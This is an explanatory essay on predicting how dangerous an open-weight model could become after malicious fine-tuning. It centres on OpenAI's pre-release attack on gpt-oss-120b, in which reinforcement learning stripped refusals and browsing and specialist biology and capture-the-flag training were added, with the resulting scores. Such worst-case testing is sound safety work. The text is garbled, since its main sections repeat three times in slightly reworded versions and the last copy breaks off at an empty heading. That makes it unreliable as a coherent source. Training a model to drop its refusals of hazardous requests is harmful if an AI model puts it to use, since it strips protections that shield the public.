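# Predicting fine-tuned hazardous capability from signals in the unmodified model

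## What is being forecast, and what the full test costs

Forecasting fine-tuned hazardous capability means estimating how well an AI model could perform dangerous tasks after further training, using quick measurements taken before that training. These tasks are mostly in biology, chemistry and computer hacking. Developers want such a forecast before they publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and before they let customers train a model whose weights stay private. Publication is the harder case because anyone can modify published weights however they like and use them without oversight, and, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes, their spread is irreversible.

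### Pretraining, fine-tuning and refusals

Developers first pretrain a language model on text, adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one). For a large model, the text runs to trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Given an exam question, it may well produce four more exam questions. Further training on dialogues and tasks turns it into a chat model, which follows instructions.

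Fine-tuning is training a finished model on new data, and it has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. An attacker can use either method. Every forecast starts from the unmodified model, which is the base or chat model as its developer would release it, before an attacker has trained it.

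Developers also train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal is weak evidence of inability, since a model may decline to explain a procedure it could describe in detail, and it will then score zero on a test that needs an answer. Malicious fine-tuning can aim to remove the refusals, raise the model's skill, or both. The extra skill may come from elicitation, which draws out an ability the model already has, or from learning something new.

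### Scoring danger by proxy

Evaluators measure biological danger with stand-ins rather than by letting a model coach a novice through making a pathogen. The cheapest stand-in is a multiple-choice quiz. The best known, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), mostly measures recall, using four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A computer can grade it in minutes, and random guessing scores about 25%.

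Laboratory work depends more on noticing what went wrong, so other tests target that skill. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) uses two such tests. In it, OpenAI researchers describe how they attacked one of their own models before release. The paper's version of ProtocolQA takes a published lab procedure, inserts an error, describes the failed result and asks for the fix in a short answer. TroubleshootingBench does something similar with 52 procedures that PhD scientists had used in the lab and that are not available online, so a model is less likely to have memorised them. The paper also uses a multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge, which people in a field have but rarely write down, and a set of long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from ideation to release.

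The standard exercise for hacking is the capture-the-flag challenge. The evaluator hides a string of text, the flag, behind a flaw in software, and the model has to exploit the flaw to retrieve the text. Grading is automatic, so these challenges are also convenient for training, with a correct flag earning the reward. A cyber range is a longer exercise in which the model must chain several steps into a whole attack on a simulated network. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, cautions that its ranges lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected real network. Newer suites are more realistic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes one built on off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities.

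A low proxy score is more informative than a high one. Wallace and colleagues say that doing badly on their hacking tests strongly suggests a model lacks some necessary skill, but doing well does not guarantee dangerous ability. Whether a model counts as "expert level" also depends on the baseline. For the tacit-knowledge questions, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two expert baselines. A PhD expert at the 80th percentile scores 63%, and the experts' most common answers score 80%. Every model in OpenAI's comparison scored above 63%, but none scored above 80%.

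### The fine-tuned ceiling and its budget

The quantity to forecast is the best score that an attacker could reach, which makes it a maximum over many possible attacks. Write M for the unmodified model, T for the hazardous task, and B for the attacker's budget of data, compute and skill. A training recipe r turns M into a new model r(M), which gets some score S on the task. The fine-tuned ceiling is then

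C(M, T, B) = the maximum of S(r(M), T) over every recipe r that B can pay for.

A recipe combines many choices. In the threat model of *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why defences against malicious fine-tuning wear off, the attacker controls the data, the training objective, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the learning-rate schedule (how large each update is, and when) and the number of updates. The attacker also wants a model that still works after fine-tuning, so a model that complies with every request but answers in broken sentences is no use. Recipes that train on the test's own questions also have to be excluded, because otherwise the maximum score would measure memorisation.

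A larger budget B only adds recipes to the list, so the ceiling can rise with B but never fall. Without B, the forecast is nearly empty. Training a model on a billion tokens of virology papers will probably make it much better at a virology quiz, even if those papers were already in its pretraining text. If the attacker also has more papers, more expert-written questions, more hardware and a few good engineers, many written tests will saturate, whichever model the attacker started from. "This model could reach 90%" is then true of almost every model, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Adding a budget, as in "This model could reach 90% with $10,000 of compute, public data and one competent engineer", makes it a claim that somebody could check and a developer could act on.

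An attacker's budget includes more than money. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says that developers routinely leave the attacker implicit or specify it inconsistently, and proposes fixing six attributes before any evaluation begins: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. An attacker can have some of these and lack others. Hacking challenges come with automatic grading, so an attacker with plenty of compute but no access to experts can still train a model on them, whereas good data on debugging a wet-lab procedure requires people with lab experience. The same million dollars may therefore buy quite different amounts of progress in the two domains.

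### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss-120b

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it tried to measure directly the most hazardous capability that fine-tuning could produce in the larger model. Wallace and colleagues' account of that work is the most useful public example of what the full test involves.

They assumed an attacker with strong technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a compute budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. According to the model card, the original training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 GPUs. At an illustrative two dollars an hour, that is $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum, so the attacker seems to be limited more by know-how than by money.

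The team worked on biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category that OpenAI tracks, because they judged that the model was not close to a worrying level there. They first ran reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals near 0% without damaging general ability. For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while reasoning and added specialist question sets, some public and some internal. One of the public sets was WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, which could therefore no longer be used to test the trained model. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in a working terminal and held back the professional-level ones for the final evaluation.

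Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the tuned model with o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are private. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the capability level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The team also compared the tuned model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers. The table gives the team's biology scores in per cent, with each stage of the attack added to the one before.

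| Test | As released | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | o3, no refusals, browsing | Best other open model, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) |
| Long-form threat questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) |
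| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) |

Differences of a point or two mean little, since some of the confidence intervals are several points wide. The paper's text reports the tuned model one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but its chart shows it 1.2 points behind. A forecast that tuning changes nothing would have missed by 71.5 points on the long-form questions, and removing refusals accounts for 62.5 of those points. If the forecast starts from the version without refusals, it misses by 2 to 9 points on each of the four tests. Most of that remainder came from web browsing. The biology training added 4.6 points on the long-form questions and less than 3 on each of the other tests.

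On these tests, a developer who only switched off this model's refusals and gave it a browser would have come close to the result of the full attack. That is encouraging for forecasts based on signals that are easy to collect, but gpt-oss-120b had already been through extensive reinforcement learning before release, and the researchers did not expect a little more to produce dramatic gains. A base model, or a chat model with lighter training, could have much more room to improve.

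The tuned model still fell well short of the expert baselines for protocol debugging, which were 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, even though the team had built a data set for this task by having o3 insert errors into existing procedures. Taking the majority answer from many copies of the model did not raise the score on the multiple-choice tacit-knowledge set. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On these, the tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

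The attack achieved very little in cybersecurity. The tuned model's score on professional challenges rose slightly but stayed within the original model's confidence interval, and the model card puts the tuned model 3 percentage points below o3. No model succeeded unaided on any of the five cyber-range scenarios. Removing refusals and training with a browser had helped most in biology, but they were no use here. The released model had never refused these exercises, and even after training with a browser the tuned model did not try to browse 74% of the time. Browsing turned up something helpful in only 4% of cases. The tuned model's failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and had gpt-oss choose the best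 of several proposed next steps, but nothing added more than four points.

These hacking scores are from 2025. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's results on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a few months. According to The Decoder, AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. An attacker today starts from a far stronger model than gpt-oss-120b, and we can't infer from the small gain from tuning in that one study how much tuning would improve its successors.

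One side result concerns a popular safeguard, leaving hazardous material out of pretraining. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity content from the pretraining text of gpt-oss and roughly halved the quantity of several biology-related data sets. It did not do this halving for o4-mini, its closed model of similar general ability. If the missing text mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini on biology once both models had been trained not to refuse, but it did not. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the filtering brought no easy safety gains, and suggest that an attacker might likewise gain little from extra pretraining on biology text. I put modest weight on either claim.

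## What is being forecast, and what the full test costs

Forecasting fine-tuned hazardous capability means estimating how well an AI model could perform dangerous tasks after further training, using measurements that take little compute and are made before that training. These tasks are mostly in biology, chemistry and computer hacking. Developers want such a forecast before they publish a model's weights (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) and before they let customers train a model whose weights stay private. Publication is the harder case because anyone can modify published weights arbitrarily and use them without oversight, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that their spread is irreversible.

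### Pretraining, fine-tuning and refusals

A developer first pretrains a language model on text, adjusting its weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). For a large model, the text runs to trillions of tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and may well respond to an exam question with four more exam questions instead of an answer. Further training on dialogues and tasks turns the base model into a chat model, which follows instructions.

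Fine-tuning is training a finished model on new data. It has two main forms, and an attacker can use either. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Every forecast starts from the unmodified model, meaning the base or chat model as its developer would release it, before an attacker trains it further.

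Developers also train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal is weak evidence about ability, because a model may decline to explain a procedure it could describe in detail, and it will then score zero on a test that requires an answer. Malicious fine-tuning can therefore aim to remove refusals, raise skill, or both. The extra skill may come from elicitation, which draws out an ability the model already has, or from learning something new.

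### Scoring danger by proxy

Evaluators measure biological danger with stand-ins rather than by letting a model coach a novice through making a pathogen. The easiest stand-in to run is a multiple-choice test. The best known, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), consists of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and mostly measures recall. A computer can grade it in minutes, and blind guessing earns 25%.

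Laboratory work depends more on noticing what went wrong, so other tests target that. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers attacked one of their own models before release, and they used two such tests. In their version of ProtocolQA, the model reads a published lab procedure with an error inserted and a description of the failed result, then gives the fix in a short answer. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses 52 procedures that PhD scientists had used in the lab and that do not appear online, so a model is less likely to have memorised them. The researchers also used a multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge, which people in a field have but rarely write down, and long-form questions covering five stages of creating a biological threat, from ideation to release.

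The standard exercise for hacking is the capture-the-flag challenge. The evaluator hides a string of text, the flag, behind a flaw in software, and the model has to exploit the flaw to retrieve it. Grading is automatic, so these challenges are also convenient for training, where a correct flag can serve as the reward. A cyber range is a longer exercise in which the model must chain several steps into a whole attack on a simulated network. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, cautions that its ranges lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected real network. Newer suites are closer to real conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes one that uses off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities.

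A low proxy score can reveal more than a high one. Wallace and colleagues say that a low score on their hacking tests strongly suggests a model lacks some necessary skill, but a high score does not guarantee dangerous ability. "Expert level" can also mean different things. For the tacit-knowledge questions, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two expert thresholds, 63% (the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile) and 80% (the score of the experts' consensus answers). Every model in OpenAI's comparison cleared the first threshold but not the second.

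### The fine-tuned ceiling and its budget

The quantity to forecast is the best score that an attacker could reach, which makes it a maximum over many possible attacks. Write M for the unmodified model, T for the hazardous task, and B for the attacker's budget of data, compute and skill. A training recipe r turns M into a new model r(M), which gets some score S on the task. The fine-tuned ceiling is then

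C(M, T, B) = the maximum of S(r(M), T) over every recipe r that B can pay for.

A recipe includes many choices. In the threat model of *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode, the attacker controls the data, the training objective, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the learning-rate schedule (how large the updates are, and when) and the number of updates. The attacker also wants a model that still works afterwards, so one that complies with every request but in broken sentences would not be useful to them. The definition has to exclude recipes that train on the test's own questions, because otherwise the maximum would measure memorisation.

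The ceiling can rise with B but never fall, because a larger budget only adds recipes to the list. A forecast that omits B is nearly empty. A model trained further on a billion tokens of virology papers will probably do much better on a virology quiz, even if those papers were already in its pretraining text. If the attacker has more papers, more expert-written questions, more hardware and a few good engineers, many written tests will saturate, whichever model the attacker started from. "This model could reach 90%" is then true of almost every model and doesn't help distinguish between them. Specifying the budget, as in "This model could reach 90% with $10,000 of compute, public data and one competent engineer", makes the forecast a claim that somebody could check and a developer could act on.

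Money is only one part of the budget. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says developers routinely leave the attacker implicit or specify it inconsistently, and proposes fixing six attributes before any evaluation begins: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. An attacker can have some of these and lack others. Hacking challenges come with automatic grading, so an attacker with plenty of compute but no access to experts can still train on them. Good data on debugging a wet-lab procedure requires people who have done the procedure. The same million dollars may therefore buy quite different progress in the two domains.

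### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss-120b

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it tried to measure directly how hazardous the larger model's capabilities could become through fine-tuning. The resulting study describes the full test in some detail.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had strong technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a compute budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. OpenAI puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on H100s, a type of data-centre chip. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is also seven figures, so this attacker seems to be limited more by know-how than by money.

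The team worked on biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category that OpenAI tracks, because they judged that the model was not close to a worrying level there. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals near 0% without damaging general ability. For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while reasoning and added specialist question sets, some public and some internal. One of the public sets was WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, which could no longer be used to measure the result because the model had trained on them. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in a working terminal and held back the professional-level ones for the final evaluation.

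The team mainly compared its results with those of o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High", the danger threshold in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The comparison also included three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives the biology scores from Wallace and colleagues in per cent, with each stage of the attack applied on top of the earlier ones.

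| Test | As released | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | o3, no refusals, browsing | Best other open model, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) |
| Long-form threat questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) |
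| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) |

Differences of a point or two here mean little, since some of the confidence intervals are several points wide. The tuned model is one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge in the paper's text, but 1.2 points behind in its chart. A naive forecast that tuning changes nothing would have missed by 71.5 points on the long-form questions, and removing refusals accounts for 62.5 of those points. If the starting point is the version without refusals, the same forecast misses by between 2 and 9 points on each of the four tests. Browsing accounts for about two thirds of that remaining error across the four tests.

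So on these tests, removing this model's refusals and adding a browser was enough to score within five points of the whole attack. That is encouraging for signals that take less work than the full test. But gpt-oss-120b had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before release, and the researchers did not expect a little more to produce dramatic gains. A base model, or a chat model with lighter training, could improve much more.

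The tuned model fell well short of the expert thresholds for debugging protocols, which were 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, even though the team had built a data set for this task by having o3 insert errors into existing procedures. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model did not improve the tacit-knowledge score. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On these, the tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

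In cybersecurity the attack achieved very little. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the confidence interval of the original, and OpenAI puts the tuned model 3 percentage points below o3. No model completed any of the five cyber-range scenarios unaided. Removing refusals and training with a browser, which had helped most in biology, did not help here. The released model had never refused these exercises, and the tuned model did not try to browse 74% of the time. Browsing turned up something helpful in only 4% of cases. The tuned model failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and had gpt-oss choose the best of several proposed next steps, but neither method added more than four points.

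These hacking scores are from 2025. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a few months. The Decoder reports that the best open-weight models now match closed models from four to seven months earlier. An attacker today starts from a far stronger model than gpt-oss-120b, so the small gain from tuning in that one study is a poor guide to the gain from tuning its successors.

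One side result concerns a popular safeguard, leaving hazardous material out of pretraining. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity content from gpt-oss's pretraining text and roughly halved several biology-related data sets. It had not halved them for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. If the missing text mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology once Wallace and colleagues had trained both models not to refuse, but it did not. They conclude that the filtering brought no easy safety gains, and suggest that an attacker might likewise find no quick gains in extra pretraining on biology text. The evidence for both conclusions is weak. The comparison covers only one pair of models, which may differ in other ways, and the halved biology data sets were still large. The researchers also say elsewhere in the paper that restoring the filtered documents might further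 raise the maximum capability an attacker could reach.

### What the result decided, and what it cost

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after tuning with the company's best methods. OpenAI also concluded that, for biology, releasing the model would not add much to what attackers could already download, because on most tests some existing open model scored close to the tuned model. Both findings contributed to the decision to release it.

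The comparison behind that second answer is uneven because the researchers applied the full fine-tuning procedure to gpt-oss and none of it to DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen. The table therefore understates the maximum capability of those three models. This bias doesn't affect the conclusion about whether gpt-oss made matters worse, since fine-tuning the other models would only have made gpt-oss look less novel. But the table can't be used to rank the models by maximum capability. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging a release only by its margin over existing models, because a series of small improvements could bring open models to High without any single step looking large.

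OpenAI, one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, ran this test on a single release candidate, plus a preliminary run on o4-mini. It left the rival models untuned because it did not have the capacity to tune them all. This is clear evidence of how many resources the test takes. Besides compute, OpenAI needed specialist data, outside reviewers, and 19 PhD scientists to set the human baseline on ProtocolQA and another 12 for TroubleshootingBench. When it later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of versions fine-tuned to classify content, OpenAI relied on a forecast instead of a new test. It reasoned, sensibly enough, that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied because no biology or cybersecurity data had gone into the new versions.

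### Why even the full test undershoots

A test tries some recipes and reports the best score among them, while the ceiling is the best score over all the recipes that the budget allows. The reported score can therefore equal the ceiling or fall below it, and we can't tell which from the result. Measurement noise can also inflate the best of several runs. If an attack takes a model past a danger threshold, the ceiling must lie beyond that threshold, but a failed attack proves only that those recipes failed. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who made the general point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Ordinary testing of the released version is weaker still, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats it as a lower bound on the worst case.

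## What is being forecast, and what the full test costs

Forecasting fine-tuned hazardous capability means estimating how well an AI model could perform dangerous tasks after further training, using measurements that take few resources and are made before that training. The dangerous tasks are mostly in biology, chemistry and computer hacking. Developers want such a forecast before they publish a model's weights (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) and before they let customers train a model whose weights stay private. Publication is the harder case, because anyone can modify published weights however they like and use them without oversight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also notes that the spread of published weights is irreversible.

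### Pretraining, fine-tuning and refusals

In pretraining, the developer trains a language model on text, adjusting its weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). A large model trains on trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may well respond to an exam question with more exam questions instead of an answer. Further training on dialogues and tasks turns it into a chat model, which follows instructions.

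Fine-tuning is training a finished model on new data, and it has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. An attacker can use either method. Every forecast starts from the unmodified model, which is the base or chat model as its developer would release it, before an attacker trains it further.

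Developers also train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since it may refuse to explain a procedure it knows in detail, and a test that requires an answer will score that refusal as zero. Malicious fine-tuning can therefore aim to remove the refusals, to increase the model's skill, or both. The added skill may come from elicitation, which draws out an ability the model already has, or from learning something new.

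### Scoring danger by proxy

Evaluators measure a model's biological danger with stand-in tests rather than by letting it coach a novice through making a pathogen. The cheapest stand-in is a multiple-choice test. The best known, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), mostly measures recall, using four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A computer can grade it in minutes, and random guessing scores 25%.

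Laboratory work depends more on noticing what went wrong, so other tests target that. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers attacked one of their own models before release, and it includes two of these tests. In their version of ProtocolQA, the model gets a published lab procedure with an error inserted and a description of the failed result, and must give the fix in a short answer. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses 52 procedures that PhD scientists had used at the bench and that do not appear online, so a model is less likely to have memorised them. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which people in a field have but rarely write down, and long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from ideation to release.

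The standard hacking exercise is the capture-the-flag challenge. The evaluator hides a string of text, the flag, behind a software flaw that the model must exploit to retrieve it. Grading is automatic, and a correct flag can serve directly as a reward, so these challenges are also convenient for training. A cyber range is a longer exercise in which the model must chain several steps into a whole attack on a simulated network. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, cautions that its ranges lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected real network. Newer suites are more realistic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes one that uses off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities.

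A low proxy score is more informative than a high one. Wallace and colleagues say that doing badly on their hacking tests strongly suggests a model lacks some necessary skill, while doing well does not guarantee dangerous ability. The meaning of "expert level" also depends on the baseline. For the tacit-knowledge questions, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two expert baselines, 63% (the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile) and 80% (the score of the experts' consensus answers). Every model in OpenAI's comparison scored above 63%, but none scored above 80%.

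### The fine-tuned ceiling and its budget

The quantity to forecast is the best score that an attacker could reach, which makes it a maximum over many possible attacks. Write M for the unmodified model, T for the hazardous task, and B for the attacker's budget of data, compute and skill. A training recipe r turns M into a new model r(M), which gets some score S on the task. The fine-tuned ceiling is then

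C(M, T, B) = the maximum of S(r(M), T) over every recipe r that B can pay for.

A recipe includes the data, the training objective, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the learning-rate schedule (how large the updates are, and when) and the number of updates. The attacker controls all of these in the threat model of *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode. That attacker also wants a model that still works afterwards, so one that complies with every request in broken sentences is no use. The definition has to exclude recipes that train on the test's own questions, because otherwise the maximum across recipes would measure memorisation.

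A larger budget only adds recipes to the list, so the ceiling can rise with B but never fall. A forecast that leaves out B is nearly empty. Training on a billion tokens of virology papers will probably make a model much better at a virology quiz, even if those papers were already in its pretraining text. With more papers, more expert-written questions, more hardware and a few good engineers, an attacker will saturate many written tests, whichever model they started from. "This model could reach 90%" is then true of almost every model and doesn't help tell them apart. Adding a budget, as in "This model could reach 90% with $10,000 of compute, public data and one competent engineer", makes the forecast a claim that somebody could check and a developer could act on.

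The attacker's budget includes more than money. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers routinely leave the attacker implicit or specify it inconsistently, and proposes setting six attributes before any evaluation begins: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. An attacker can be strong in some of these and weak in others. One with plenty of compute but no access to experts can still train on hacking challenges, because they come with automatic grading. Good data on debugging a wet-lab procedure has to come from people who have done the procedure. A million dollars may therefore buy quite different progress in the two domains.

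### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss-120b

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It had first tried to measure directly how much hazardous capability fine-tuning could give the larger model, and its study describes in some detail what the full test involves.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a compute budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. They also assumed the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on H100s, a type of data-centre chip. At an illustrative two dollars an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum, so know-how seems to limit this attacker more than money does.

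The team worked on biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category that OpenAI tracks, because they judged that the model was not close to a worrying level there. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals near 0% without damaging general ability. For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while reasoning and added specialist question sets, some public and some internal. The public sets included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so those questions could no longer be used to measure the result. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in a working terminal and held back the professional-level ones for the final evaluation.

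The main comparison was with o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High", the danger threshold in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The team also compared three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives the biology scores from Wallace and colleagues in per cent, with the stages of the attack applied cumulatively.

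| Test | As released | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | o3, no refusals, browsing | Best other open model, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) |
| Long-form threat questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) |
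| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) |

Differences of a point or two mean little here, since some of the confidence intervals are several points wide. The paper's text puts the tuned model one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, while its chart puts it 1.2 points behind. A naive forecast that tuning changes nothing would have missed by 71.5 points on the long-form questions, and removing refusals accounts for 62.5 of those points. When the forecast starts from the version without refusals, it misses by between 2 and 9 points on each of the four tests. Browsing accounts for about two thirds of that remaining error across the four tests.

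Removing gpt-oss-120b's refusals and adding a browser would have been enough to score within five points of the full attack on these tests. That is encouraging for signals that take little work to measure. But the model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before release, and the researchers did not expect dramatic gains from a little more. A base model, or a chat model with lighter training, could have much more room to improve.

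The tuned model still fell well short of the expert thresholds for protocol debugging, 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, even though the team had built a data set for this task by having o3 insert errors into existing procedures. Sampling many answers from the model and taking the most common one did not improve the tacit-knowledge score. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On these, the tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

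The attack achieved very little in cybersecurity. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but stayed within the original model's confidence interval, and OpenAI puts the tuned model 3 percentage points below o3. No model succeeded unaided on any of the five cyber-range scenarios. Removing refusals and adding browsing had helped most in biology, but neither helped here. The released model had never refused these exercises. Even after training with a browser, the tuned model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4% of cases. The model failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and had gpt-oss choose the best of several proposed next steps, but neither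 method added more than four points.

These hacking scores are from 2025. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's results on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a few months. The Decoder reports that recent open-weight models match closed models from four to seven months earlier. An attacker today starts from a far stronger model than gpt-oss-120b, and the small gain from tuning in that one study is a poor guide to the gain from tuning later models.

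One side result bears on the popular safeguard of leaving hazardous material out of pretraining. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity content from the pretraining text of gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology-related data sets. It had not done this halving for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. If the missing text mattered, gpt-oss should have lagged o4-mini on biology once the team had trained both models not to refuse, but it did not. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the filtering brought no easy safety gains, and suggest that an attacker might likewise find no quick gains in extra pretraining on biology text. The evidence for both conclusions is weak. The comparison covers one pair of models that may differ in other ways, and half of a large biology collection is still large. The researchers also say elsewhere in the paper that restoring the filtered documents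 might further raise the model's maximum capability.

### What the result decided, and what it cost

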